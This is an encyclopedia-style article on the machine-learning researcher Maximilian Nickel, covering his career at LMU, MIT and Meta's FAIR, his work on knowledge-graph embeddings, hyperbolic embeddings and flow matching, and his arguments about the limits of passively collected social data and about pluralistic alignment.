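# Maximilian Nickel: Career, Research and Views on Pluralistic Alignment

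## Career and posts, from Munich to Meta

Maximilian Nickel, who also publishes as Max Nickel, is a machine-learning researcher who joined Facebook's AI research laboratory, now called FAIR and part of Meta, in 2016. He became known for methods for learning from large databases of linked facts. Later he worked on the geometry of such data and on generative models, which produce new examples similar to those they learned from. Since 2024 he has also taken positions on what data from social systems can prove and on how AI models should learn preferences that differ between people.

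Both questions bear on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Developers rely heavily on human judgements for this, and the judgements conflict. When it announced a seminar in 2026, the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto said that current training methods typically average people's feedback into one model for everyone, which can silence minorities and copes badly with conflicting cultural norms. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems that serve people whose values and preferences differ. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford University, Sorensen (2025) gave the example of asking a language model to tell a joke. A great many jokes would be valid answers, so training the model towards a single correct one would make little sense.

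Researchers distinguish three versions of pluralistic alignment. If a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, a model following Overton pluralism sets out the range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from whichever standpoint the user requests. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population would. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with coverage up to October 2026, uses the names of these three versions as search terms.

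Work of this kind needs a preference dataset, a record of which of several model responses people chose. One entry might contain a request for advice about a quarrel with a brother, four replies from a model, and a note that an annotator in Brazil preferred the third. Developers then train a model to give replies like the chosen ones more often. Nickel and fourteen co-authors wrote *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a preference dataset called Community Alignment.

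### Munich

Nickel studied at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), first for a diploma, at that time the usual German degree before a doctorate, and then for a doctorate. In his doctoral thesis, *Tensor Factorization for Relational Learning* (2013), he thanks Hans-Peter Kriegel and Matthias Schubert at LMU for advice that began during his diploma. He was also a research assistant at Siemens Corporate Technology, the industrial group's research arm, from 2010 to 2013, according to his Meta AI staff profile, *Maximilian Nickel*. Volker Tresp, who supervised the thesis, worked at both LMU and Siemens. Nickel's laboratory colleagues at Siemens were Xueyan Jiang, Denis Krompaß and Yi Huang. Jiang and Krompaß continued to write papers with him after he left.

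The thesis is about relational learning, or learning from data made up mainly of relationships between things. Its most important application is the knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Munich, located in, Germany). According to Nickel, public linked databases then held over 60 billion facts. These databases have gaps, and they also contain errors, particularly where programs have extracted the facts from ordinary text. Billions of triples are too many to check by hand.

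Nickel had a program learn a list of numbers for each entity, now called an embedding, so that calculations on the numbers would predict facts about the entity. Real embeddings contain many more than two numbers, but suppose Munich's were 0.9 and 0.2, and Hamburg's were 0.8 and 0.3. The two lists would be close because the cities appear in similar facts. A calculation that gives a high score to (Munich, located in, Germany) would then also give a high score to (Hamburg, located in, Germany), even if nobody had entered the second triple.

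The model in the thesis, RESCAL, could handle the core of YAGO2, a large knowledge base, on a single desktop computer. YAGO2 came from Gerhard Weikum's group at the Max Planck Institute in Saarbrücken, which Nickel visited during his doctorate. He says the visit gave him a different perspective on his work. Tresp was the first examiner of the thesis and Weikum the second. Nickel submitted it on 25 July 2013 and defended it on 14 August, and the university awarded the doctorate *summa cum laude*, its highest grade.

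### Postdoctoral years at MIT

Nickel next became a postdoctoral fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the Laboratory for Computational and Statistical Learning (LCSL) and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. His biographies don't say when he started, but he was there by 2014. *Reducing the Rank in Relational Factorization Models by Including Observable Patterns*, a paper he wrote with Jiang and Tresp for that year's NeurIPS conference, lists his address as LCSL and the "Poggio Lab" at MIT. Tomaso Poggio studies both human and machine learning.

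The same paper lists a second affiliation for Nickel, the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia in Genoa. This is probably because LCSL was a joint laboratory of MIT and the Italian institute, so its members could list both. This isn't stated in the paper or in Nickel's biographies, which mention only MIT. The second affiliation is therefore weak evidence that he worked in Genoa.

At MIT his closest collaborators were Poggio and Lorenzo Rosasco, with whom he developed holographic embeddings, a more compact way to represent a knowledge graph. But the Munich connection stayed strong. Of the four papers on CBMM's *Maximilian Nickel*, the centre's list of his publications from 2014 to 2016, three have Tresp as a co-author:

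- The NeurIPS paper with Jiang asked how many hidden factors a model needs in order to reproduce a knowledge graph.
- Krompaß led a paper on answering queries from a database whose facts are only probable.
- A long review of machine learning for knowledge graphs, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in 2016, brought in Kevin Murphy and Evgeniy Gabrilovich, two researchers at Google.

So the postdoctoral years extended the programme of the thesis more than they replaced it.

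### Research at FAIR

In 2016 Nickel moved to Facebook's laboratory as a research scientist, based in New York. On his personal page, *Maximilian Nickel*, he also lists roles there as research scientist manager and as research area lead for "Machine Learning and Society & Responsible AI", without dates. The second role suggests that his papers on social data and preferences were part of his job at Meta.

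Nickel worked with a much wider circle of co-authors at FAIR. The table lists the main collaborations, drawn largely from Meta AI's profile of him and two bibliographies, dblp's *Maximilian Nickel* and ML Anthology's *Nickel, Maximilian*.

| Years | Main collaborators | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Douwe Kiela, Stephen Roller | Hierarchies of concepts, including Poincaré embeddings, and ways to find such hierarchies in text |
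| 2019 | Matt Le, Y-Lan Boureau | How to test whether a question-answering model can track other people's beliefs |
| 2020 | Matt Le, Mark Ibrahim, Levent Sagun, Timothée Lacroix | Fine-grained forecasts of COVID-19 |
| 2020–2024 | Yaron Lipman, Ricky Chen, Brandon Amos, Emile Mathieu, Heli Ben-Hamu | Learning on curved spaces and generative models, including flow matching |
| 2023 | David Liu, Virginie Do, Nicolas Usunier | Fairness between groups when the demographic data are missing |
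| 2024 | Arpit Agarwal, Lakshminarayanan Subramanian | Getting useful feedback from people who act strategically |
| 2025 | Smitha Milli, Manon Revel, Lily Hong Zhang | Ranking comments so that they represent a public, and the Community Alignment dataset |

The periods overlap, and Nickel's work turned towards society more gradually than the alignment papers alone suggest. The COVID-19 forecasts already dealt with a social system that nobody could experiment on freely. In 2021, *Maximilian Nickel*, a speaker biography for the LOGML summer school, listed computational social science among the applications of his work, alongside network science and artificial intelligence. The fairness paper, two years later, used the links in a social network in place of demographic labels.

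Nickel is the sole author of the 2024 paper on passive data collection, so its claims are his own. The 2025 papers are joint work, which makes his individual opinions harder to identify. Zhang is the first author of the Community Alignment paper and Revel of the one on ranking, and Nickel is listed last on both. In machine learning, the last author is usually a senior researcher who guided the project, but author order doesn't show who argued for which claim.

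### FAIR's place within Meta

Mark Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded FAIR in December 2013 to do open research, with no duty to serve a particular product. That freedom had already narrowed by the start of 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* that Meta folded FAIR into its virtual-reality division in 2022, then combined it in January 2024 with the team that built generative AI products. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees, many of whom described a laboratory in slow decline, with less computing power than the product teams. LeCun rejected this and called the change "a new beginning" in which FAIR would return to long-term research. The former employees may have grievances, and one of them expected exploratory research to come back into favour.

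Events over the following months mostly supported the critics. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research and the head of FAIR, announced in April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May, as Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025) reported. Robert Fergus, one of FAIR's founders, returned from Google DeepMind to lead it. At the end of June Zuckerberg created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, and put FAIR inside it. In August Wang split the division into four groups: FAIR, TBD Lab (which works on large language models), a products group and an infrastructure group. The title of Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* shows how often Meta was reorganizing this work. BTW Media, which reported on Wang's memo, wrote that FAIR's research would now contribute more directly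 to model development.

In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more* that the cuts affected FAIR, among other teams, but not TBD Lab, which kept hiring. LeCun left the company in November.

FAIR survived these changes in a different form. A job notice from April 2026, Meta's *AI Research Scientist* (2026), carries the label "MSL FAIR Foundations", which places the laboratory within the new division. The post was on a team that measures what Meta's models can do. Meta's *Research Scientist, FAIR SGT* (2026), a May notice for another position at FAIR in New York, describes fundamental research on language models alongside work for products and for the company's most advanced models. By the end of June, Meta had a new vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, according to Chow (2026) in *Meta’s new AI research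 chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*. Song's title resembles Pineau's, but Song may not run FAIR as Pineau did.

Some of Nickel's research fits this mandate better than the rest. A company that builds language models can clearly use a preference dataset to train them, but it is harder to see how proofs about the limits of social data would help it build its next model.

The latest dated evidence for Nickel's own post comes from 2025. In July he and his co-authors presented the Community Alignment dataset, which they released through Facebook's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The bibliography *Maximilian Nickel*, which counts at least 58 papers since 2011, lists another from September 2025, on the sameness of language models' output. His personal page and the Knight First Amendment Institute's biography, *Maximilian Nickel*, both describe him in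 the present tense as a research scientist at FAIR, but neither is dated. That is therefore the best-supported description of his post as of July 2025. All the dated evidence is from before the October cuts, so it cannot show whether he still held the post at the end of 2026.

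## Mathematical methods: knowledge graphs, hyperbolic space and generative models

Most of Nickel's technical work up to 2018 deals with the problem that embeddings have to be longer as the patterns in the data become more complicated. Longer embeddings take more memory and time, and they make it easier for a program to memorize the known facts instead of learning patterns that carry over to unknown ones. RESCAL, holographic embeddings and Poincaré embeddings were all designed to capture more structure with fewer numbers. Flow matching, a later method for generating images and other data, came out of a separate collaboration.

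### RESCAL

Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel published RESCAL in 2011, and Nickel developed it fully in his thesis. The method first represents all the facts in a database as a three-way array, $X$. The entry $x_{ijk}$ is 1 if the database contains the triple in which entity $i$ stands in relation $k$ to entity $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ entities and $m$ relations, the array is a stack of $m$ tables, one for each relation, each $n$ by $n$. One table might record who belonged to which party, and another who was whose vice president.

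RESCAL approximates each of these tables, or slices, by a product of smaller ones:

$$X_k \approx A R_k A^\top$$

Here $A$ has one row for each entity and $r$ columns, where $r$, the rank, is the number of hidden factors the user chooses. Row $i$ of $A$, written $a_i$, is the embedding of entity $i$. Each relation $k$ has its own $r$ by $r$ table, $R_k$. The entry in row $p$ and column $q$ of $R_k$ is the weight given to the combination of factor $p$ in the subject and factor $q$ in the object. $A^\top$ is $A$ with its rows and columns swapped. For a single triple, the formula gives the score $a_i^\top R_k a_j$, and a higher score means the triple is more likely to be true.

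The program fits the model by adjusting $A$ and all the $R_k$ to reduce the squared error between the scores and the ones and zeros in the array. A penalty on large values discourages memorization. The program alternates between improving $A$ with the $R_k$ fixed and improving the $R_k$ with $A$ fixed until the error stops falling.

The thesis contains an example with two factors that is small enough to work by hand:

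$$R_k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the first factor marks people, the second marks companies, and the relation is "works for". Entities 1 and 3 are then mostly people, and entity 2 is mostly a company. The 0.8 in $R_k$ means links from people to companies are likely. Multiplying $a_1$ into $R_k$ gives $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.11$ and $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$. The score for "1 works for 2" is $0.11 \times 0.2 + 0.73 \times 0.8 = 0.606$, while "1 works for 3" scores $0.11 \times 0.8 + 0.73 \times 0.2 = 0.234$. The reverse relation, "2 works for 1", scores 0.186. The two directions can score differently because $R_k$ need not be symmetric.

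The formula uses $A$ twice, so an entity has the same embedding whether it is the subject or the object of a fact. This lets facts about one entity inform predictions about another. Suppose the database records that Al was Bill's vice president and that Al was a Democrat, but gives no party for Bill. To reproduce Al's party membership, the program has to encode it in Al's embedding, which then helps determine Bill's embedding through the vice-presidential link. If Al had separate embeddings as subject and object, the object embedding would contain nothing about his party, because Al is the subject of that fact, and the information could not reach Bill's embedding.

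Nickel tested this on US presidents and vice presidents, using 78 people and 10 parties from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. He split the people into ten groups and hid the party memberships of one group at a time, leaving only the links to other people as evidence. He scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when every true membership ranks above every false one. RESCAL scored 0.820 with five factors. Ranking the parties by how common they were scored 0.464, and Tucker-2, a similar model that uses separate embeddings for subjects and objects, scored 0.311. Giving Tucker-2 the same kind of starting values as RESCAL didn't help.

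The best result, 0.836, came from a Markov logic network, a system that attaches weights to logical rules. Nickel had written its rules by hand, including the rule that presidents and their vice presidents usually share a party. With automatically learned rules, the network scored only 0.504. RESCAL came close to the hand-written version without being given the pattern. But the dataset favoured RESCAL, because Nickel designed it so that only the links could help. On three standard benchmarks, RESCAL's margins over the best rival were much smaller: 0.97 against 0.94 on kinship in an Australian tribe, 0.84 against 0.83 on relations between nations, and a tie on medical concepts.

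The core of YAGO2 was a much larger test. Nickel's array for it covered about three million entities and 38 relations. Only about 41 million of its hundreds of trillions of cells contained a one. The algorithm skips the zeros, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of entities, relations and known facts, and a desktop computer with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory was enough. In one test, Nickel hid all the type labels of a fifth of the entities at a time and had RESCAL predict them. It scored 0.96 for people and 0.98 for places, but only 0.51 for films. Adding words from Wikipedia's category names raised the film score to 0.85.

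The number of factors was harder to increase. In the original algorithm, updating the $R_k$ meant inverting an $r^2 \times r^2$ matrix, and the computation required grew with $r^5$. Nickel noticed that every entry of this matrix comes from products of entries of $A$. A known theorem then gives its singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simpler parts, directly from that of the much smaller $A$. The program never has to build the large matrix, and the computation grows with $r^3$. Doubling the number of factors now multiplies this part of the work by about 8 instead of 32.

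Each relation still needed its own table of $r^2$ numbers, and Nickel's 2014 paper with Jiang and Tresp showed that some relations require a large $r$. The textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes RESCAL as working well on data with many relations but having high computational complexity. Other researchers also cited Nickel's review of the field, *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015), some of them to define the task of filling gaps in a knowledge graph.

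### Holographic embeddings

At MIT, Nickel looked for a cheaper way to combine two entities. RESCAL multiplies every number in the subject's embedding by every number in the object's and gives each product its own weight. Nickel, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, instead added these products together in fixed groups. The operation is circular correlation. For two lists $a$ and $b$ of length $d$, numbered from 0, it gives a new list of the same length:

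$$[a \star b]_k = \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} a_i \, b_{(k+i) \bmod d}$$

The "mod $d$" means counting starts again at 0 after the end of the list. If $a = (1, 0, 2)$ and $b = (3, 1, 0)$, the first entry of $a \star b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, $1 \times 3 + 0 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 = 3$. For the second entry, $b$ shifts one place to the left and becomes $(1, 0, 3)$, which gives $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 + 2 \times 3 = 7$. Another shift gives the third entry, $1 \times 0 + 0 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 2$. So $a \star b$ is $(3, 7, 2)$, while $b \star a$ is $(3, 2, 7)$. Because the order matters, the model can represent relations that run in only one direction, such as "born in". To score a triple, the program multiplies each entry of the result by the matching entry in the relation's own list and adds the products.

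The name comes from holographic models of memory, which store and retrieve associations with similar operations. Poggio had published on them in 1973.

The holographic model represents a relation with $d$ numbers instead of $d^2$. On FB15k, a benchmark of about 15,000 entities and 1,345 relations from the knowledge graph Freebase, the best RESCAL model had 32.5 million parameters and the best holographic model had 3.3 million, even though its embeddings were longer. The time needed to compute a score also grows more slowly, with $d \log d$ instead of $d^2$.

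This saving didn't reduce accuracy. Nickel and colleagues removed one entity from each test triple and had the models rank all the candidates to fill the gap. The table shows how often the correct entity came first or in the top ten on FB15k and WN18, a benchmark of relations between words. TransE is a simpler method that treats a relation as a shift from the subject's position to the object's.

| Model | WN18, first | FB15k, first | FB15k, top ten |
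|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 11.3% | 29.7% | 74.9% |
| RESCAL | 84.2% | 23.5% | 58.7% |
| Holographic embeddings | 93.0% | 40.2% | 73.9% |

The comparison is fairer than many others because the team reimplemented every competing model and trained them all the same way. Holographic embeddings were clearly best at ranking the right answer first. On FB15k, though, TransE was slightly better at ranking it in the top ten and used about half as many parameters.

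In 2016 Théo Trouillon and colleagues proposed complex embeddings, whose entries are complex numbers. Hayashi and Shimbo proved in *On the Equivalence of Holographic and Complex Embeddings for Link Prediction* (2017) that these are equivalent to holographic embeddings. The proof uses the Fourier transform, which turns circular correlation into entry-by-entry multiplication. The transform converts holographic embeddings into complex embeddings with a particular symmetry. Conversely, any set of complex embeddings has a holographic counterpart that gives every triple the same score, up to a constant factor.

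Complex embeddings had nonetheless scored much higher than holographic embeddings on FB15k. In *Complex and Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, Trouillon and Nickel (2017) traced the gap to differences in training, which meant that Nickel's 2015 results had understated what his model could do. The holographic model had used a margin loss, which only requires a true triple to outscore a false one by a set amount. Trouillon's team had used a logistic loss, which treats each triple as a separate yes-or-no question. When they trained the same model both ways, the logistic loss raised the share of correct first answers on FB15k from 41.1% to 52.3% but made little difference on WN18. Trouillon's original scores were higher still because his team had trained with more false examples for each true one.

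Complex embeddings are faster to compute than holographic ones, so Trouillon and Nickel preferred them for predicting missing facts. They recommended the holographic form when the embeddings will be used in another program that requires real numbers. Researchers still occasionally find new uses for the holographic approach. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) uses circular correlation to score relations between grammatical symbols in a program that learns grammar from unlabelled sentences. It describes the 2015 results as state of the art "at the time".

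### Poincaré and Lorentz embeddings

Holographic embeddings reduced the computing resources needed for each dimension. At Facebook, Nickel and Douwe Kiela tried to reduce the number of dimensions by changing the space the embeddings lie in. Many datasets contain a hierarchy, such as "animal", "mammal", "dog". If every node of a tree has three children, there are 3 nodes one step below the root, 9 two steps below and 59,049 ten steps below. Flat, or Euclidean, space has too little room for this, since a disc of radius 10 has an area of about 314.

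Hyperbolic space is curved so that the area of a disc grows exponentially with its radius. A disc of radius 10 has an area of about 69,000, and each further unit of radius multiplies the area by roughly 2.7. A large tree therefore fits into two dimensions, with the root at the centre and each level in a ring further out.

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, used a version of hyperbolic space called the Poincaré ball. All points lie inside a ball of radius 1, and the distance between points $u$ and $v$ is

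$$d(u, v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + 2\,\frac{\lVert u - v \rVert^2}{(1 - \lVert u \rVert^2)(1 - \lVert v \rVert^2)}\right)$$

where $\lVert u \rVert$ is the ordinary distance of $u$ from the centre and arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Near the edge of the ball, the two factors in the denominator approach zero and distances become very large. Consider two points that are each 0.99 from the centre, in directions at right angles. By the formula they are 9.9 apart, while the route through the centre is 10.6 long, so the direct path saves only about 7%. In flat space it would save 29%. A tree has no shortcuts at all, since the only way from one branch to another leads back through a common ancestor. Distances near the edge of the ball behave in almost the same way.

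Training pulls related words together and pushes unrelated ones apart. The program receives no information about which of two related words is more general. General words are related to many others, so they tend to settle near the centre, which is fairly close to everything. Specific words end up near the edge.

The main test used the noun hierarchy of the lexical database WordNet, with 82,115 nouns and 743,241 links from a noun to a more general one. For each link, Nickel and Kiela ranked the more general noun by its distance from the first noun, among nouns to which the first had no such link, so a perfect mean rank would be 1.

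| Task | Dimensions | Euclidean mean rank | Poincaré mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known links | 5 | 3,542.3 | 4.9 |
| Reproducing known links | 200 | 1,157.3 | 3.8 |
| Predicting hidden links | 5 | 3,311.1 | 5.7 |
| Predicting hidden links | 200 | 81.5 | 4.6 |

On WordNet's nouns, hyperbolic embeddings with five dimensions did far better than Euclidean ones with 200. WordNet is close to an ideal case because its nouns form a hierarchy. Nickel and Kiela also tested four networks of scientists who had written papers together, where the advantage was large only with few dimensions. In the high-energy physics network, Euclidean embeddings predicted hidden links slightly better with 20 or more dimensions. The benefit depends on how tree-like the data are and how many dimensions the embedding has.

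A year later, Nickel and Kiela (2018) switched to different coordinates for the same space in *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry*. This made training more efficient and numerically stable and improved the embeddings of large taxonomies, especially in few dimensions.

Both papers helped start a line of research that continues. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) describes the Lorentz model as widely used because of its numerical stability, citing the 2018 paper. Researchers now build whole neural networks in hyperbolic space, with gains in computer vision tasks such as recognizing categories that form a hierarchy. But according to *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks* (2026), the usual way of building network layers in the Lorentz model loses the ability to embed hierarchies efficiently, which was the reason for using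 the model. The paper proposes a new kind of layer to restore this ability.

### Flow matching

Flow matching addresses the different problem of turning random noise into new examples of some kind of data, such as realistic images. In *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) worked with continuous normalizing flows. In these models, a neural network gives a velocity for every point at every moment, and noise that follows these velocities from time 0 to time 1 should become data. Earlier training methods had to simulate this whole process repeatedly, which was too slow for large images. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, avoided the simulation but restricted the paths the noise could take.

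The new training objective needs no simulation. The program draws a sample of noise $x_0$, a real example $x_1$ and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, it then takes the point that lies a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line between them, $x_t = (1 - t)x_0 + t x_1$, and trains the network $v$ to predict the velocity along that line:

$$\text{minimize the average of } \lVert v(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0) \rVert^2$$

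If a pixel has the value 0.2 in the noise and 0.8 in the image, halfway along it is 0.5 and the correct velocity is 0.6. The full formula leaves a tiny amount of noise around each real example. Lines from many pairs pass near the same point, so no network can match all their velocities there. With squared error, the best prediction is their average, and Lipman's team proved that following this average velocity turns the noise distribution into the data distribution. To make a new image, the user draws fresh noise and follows the learned velocities.

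Flow matching scored 14.45 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better) for 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, compared with 17.36 for a common diffusion method with the same network architecture. It also ran the network about half as often per image, 138 times rather than 264.

Nickel is fourth of the five authors, after Lipman, Ricky Chen and Heli Ben-Hamu and before Matt Le. It is hard to judge his contribution from the author order, but he had also co-written two earlier attempts to train such flows without simulation. According to Lipman and colleagues, the 2021 method fell short because it involved integrals that are hard to estimate in high dimensions, and the 2022 method because it gave biased training signals when it used small batches of data. Two teams outside Meta, Liu and colleagues and Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, share the credit because they arrived at similar objectives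 at the same time.

Other researchers adopted flow matching quickly. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists leading results in generating images, video, speech, audio and proteins, and in robotics. It also describes Chen and Lipman's extension of the method to curved spaces, which has applications in protein chemistry. *Symmetrical Flow Matching* (2025) gives a similar list and treats diffusion models as a special case of flow matching. *Flow Matching with Arbitrary Auxiliary Paths* (2026) cites versions for designing DNA sequences and for producing samples that obey physical constraints. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (October 2026) studies the theory behind the original objective.

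## What data from social systems can and cannot show

Nickel tested his knowledge-graph models by hiding some recorded facts and checking whether the models could recover them. Most machine-learning researchers evaluate models this way. But in *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), Nickel argues that such tests often can't support the conclusions people draw from them. If the data come from a social system and nobody chose which cases to record, a good score on hidden data doesn't show that the model works across the whole system.

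### Sampling and target

Held-out tests work well when the test cases are a random sample of the cases one cares about. Suppose a researcher tests a model on 10,000 random cases and marks each answer right or wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate will be within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with at least 95% probability. This is true of any model and requires no assumptions about the world beyond the random sampling.

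Developers of large AI systems rarely have such a sample. They mostly rely on passive data collection, taking whatever data a social system produces. A film site, for example, gets ratings for the films people chose to watch, often because the site recommended them. Nickel uses the term "sampling distribution" for the probability that each case is recorded. The target distribution describes the cases one wants to know about. For a recommender system, he uses a target distribution that gives every possible pair of a user and an item equal weight.

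The two distributions differ greatly in social systems, where a few items attract very many observations and most attract very few. Nickel finds this pattern in film ratings and in FB15k, the benchmark he had used to test holographic embeddings. People write far more about some entities than others, so even facts unrelated to society reach a database through a social process.

### Why sparse data leave the answer open

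The film site's data can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, with most cells empty. A "possible world" is a complete table that agrees with every recorded rating and with the researcher's assumptions. Nickel assumes that the complete table has rank at most $k$, so $k$ hidden factors can reproduce it, as in the low-rank factorization behind RESCAL. A test is valid if, for at least one model, the measured error is close to the true error in nearly all possible worlds.

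For example, suppose tastes depend on two factors, action and romance, and we know that film A is pure action and film B is pure romance. If a user gives film A four stars, we can infer how much the user likes action, but the user's rating of film B could still be anything, and other people's ratings can't determine it. We need at least $k$ ratings from a user to determine the user's taste for $k$ factors.

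The films also need enough ratings, so Nickel treats the data as a graph in which each rating links a user to a film. The $k$-core is what remains after repeatedly removing every user and film with fewer than $k$ links. A user with exactly ten ratings falls outside the 10-core if one of the rated films has only three ratings, because removing that film leaves the user with nine.

Building on earlier work on filling in incomplete tables, Nickel shows that if any user or film lies outside the $k$-core, infinitely many tables of rank $k$ or less fit the data. If all of these tables are equally likely, as he assumes, an estimate of a model's error has zero probability of falling within any fixed margin of the truth. This is also true of estimates that give extra weight to rarely recorded cases, a common way to correct for biased samples.

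The title refers to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats another on average across all conceivable worlds. Critics reply that the real world has structure, which makes learning possible. That objection is weaker against Nickel's result, since a low-rank world has a lot of structure.

His main theorem limits how many users or items can escape the problem:

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le n \, u(k) \, k^{-\alpha}$$

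Here $V$ is the number of users for whom a valid test is possible, $n$ is the total number of users, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly well-observed users become rare. The factor $u(k)$ changes so slowly that it has little effect, so the expected share of valid cases falls roughly as a power of the rank.

Nickel illustrates this with numbers that match Book Crossing, a dataset of book ratings. The minimum number of ratings per user is 8 and $\alpha$ is 2.38, so the share of users with at least $k$ ratings is $(8/k)^{2.38}$. That is 100% at rank 8, 58.8% at rank 10, 11.3% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100, or about 245 of 100,000 users. These figures are upper limits, because a user with $k$ ratings can still be outside the $k$-core.

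### The MovieLens experiment

Nickel also looked for conflicting worlds in MovieLens 100k, a real dataset of 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. He constructed 100 complete tables of approximately rank 50 that all reproduced the known ratings almost exactly, then compared them on the empty cells. For half of those cells, the largest disagreement between tables was more than 77% of the rating scale, or about three stars on a scale from one to five. The typical disagreement between two tables ranged from 23% to 49% of the scale, depending on the pair.

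These tables show that very different worlds can fit the same data, but not that such differences are typical. Nickel's program rewarded each new table for being far from the earlier ones. Using rank 50 also made disagreement easy to find, because a table of this size and rank has about 129,000 numbers that can vary freely, more than the number of known ratings. At rank 10 it would have about 26,000.

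In a second analysis, Nickel calculated which users were in a large enough core. At rank 60, a valid test was possible for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers, assuming that both groups' tastes are equally complex. If this held more widely, a site could have good evidence that its recommendations work for some groups but almost no evidence for others. However, the dataset includes only 27 technicians and 7 homemakers, so the 14% represents one person.

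### How far the argument reaches

Weighting all pairs equally is debatable. If a film site only wants to predict next month's ratings, it can reasonably test on held-out recent ratings. In 2010, Nathan Srebro and Ruslan Salakhutdinov likewise took the sampling distribution as the target. Nickel accepts that this allows valid inferences, but he thinks many applications face a different problem. He is right if the site wants to know whether it would serve people with unusual tastes. Equal weighting is less natural for factual questions, because most combinations of a subject, a relation and an object are nonsense that nobody would ask about.

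The assumption that all possible worlds are equally likely is a bigger problem. In the main theorem, ratings have no upper or lower limit, so a missing rating is as likely to be near a million stars as near three. This assumption makes the result too strong. The proof never uses the difference between the sampling and target distributions, so it also applies to a truly random sample. Suppose a site with a million users and a million films obtains ratings for 10,000 random pairs. Hardly any user in the sample has two ratings, so the test is invalid by Nickel's definition. Yet if each prediction is either right or wrong, then by Hoeffding's inequality the sample measures the average error rate to within 1.4 percentage points.

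The proceedings version of the paper briefly outlines how the results can "possibly" be extended to limited scales using a mathematical transformation. But on a limited scale, one poorly observed user can barely change the average error over a million users. The $k$-core condition is therefore more convincing as a limit on what we can know about individual users than as a limit on measuring average performance. Passive data are still a poor basis for estimating the average, because people mostly rate films they expected to like.

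One could avoid the theorem by assuming more, for instance that tastes have a rank of 5. Nickel replies that a test is then informative only if the assumption is true, so using the same test to confirm the assumption would be circular. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on held-out scores alone, but researchers can also use outside evidence, such as a small experiment in which people rate randomly chosen films. Treating all worlds as equally likely is also an assumption that the data can't confirm.

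Nickel applies the argument to language models too, because testing whether they reason correctly about facts involves the same kind of triples. He extends the theorem to triples only by summing the tables for all relations into one, and leaves the general case for later work. He acknowledges that researchers dispute whether social data follow an exact power law, but regards the broader pattern of a few heavily observed cases and many rare ones as settled.

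### More data, or better-chosen data

Nickel argues that collecting more passive data would be hopelessly inefficient. In his example with 10 million entities, it would take at least $2 \times 10^{21}$ observations, on average, to see a randomly chosen entity once. This figure appears to be wrong. The same example assumes that every entity already has at least 5 observations, which implies an average of about 8.3 and a total of about 83 million. If new data arrived in the same proportions, even the rarest entity would turn up about once in every 17 million observations. The derivation seems to use one exponent for two different things: how observations are spread across entities, and how quickly the chance of seeing an entity falls as one moves down a list ordered by popularity.

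Raising the rarest entities from 5 observations to 100 would then take about 20 times as much data, which is expensive but possible. Nickel's case against small hand-made benchmarks doesn't depend on the doubtful figure, because more than 9.9 million entities in the same example have fewer than 100 observations, far too many for a small team to cover by hand.

Nickel's most concrete remedy is to choose new data deliberately. Developers can compute the $k$-core from the data they have and look for observations that would enlarge it, or that would raise the value of $k$ for the whole graph. One more rating from a user who has nine could help more than another thousand ratings of a famous film. Because central collection would often cost too much, he also suggests participatory data curation, in which many people help build the dataset, along with open science and open-source models. He doesn't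 test these proposals in the paper. The later Community Alignment dataset is an example of deliberate collection.

### Separating usefulness from engagement

Even plentiful data may not measure what people want. Platforms usually learn from engagement, such as likes and viewing time, but people also click on things they later regret. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), with Nickel as the last of four authors, tries to infer how useful content is from whether people come back to the platform. The title refers to psychologists' distinction between fast, impulsive "System 1" decisions and slower, deliberate "System 2" ones.

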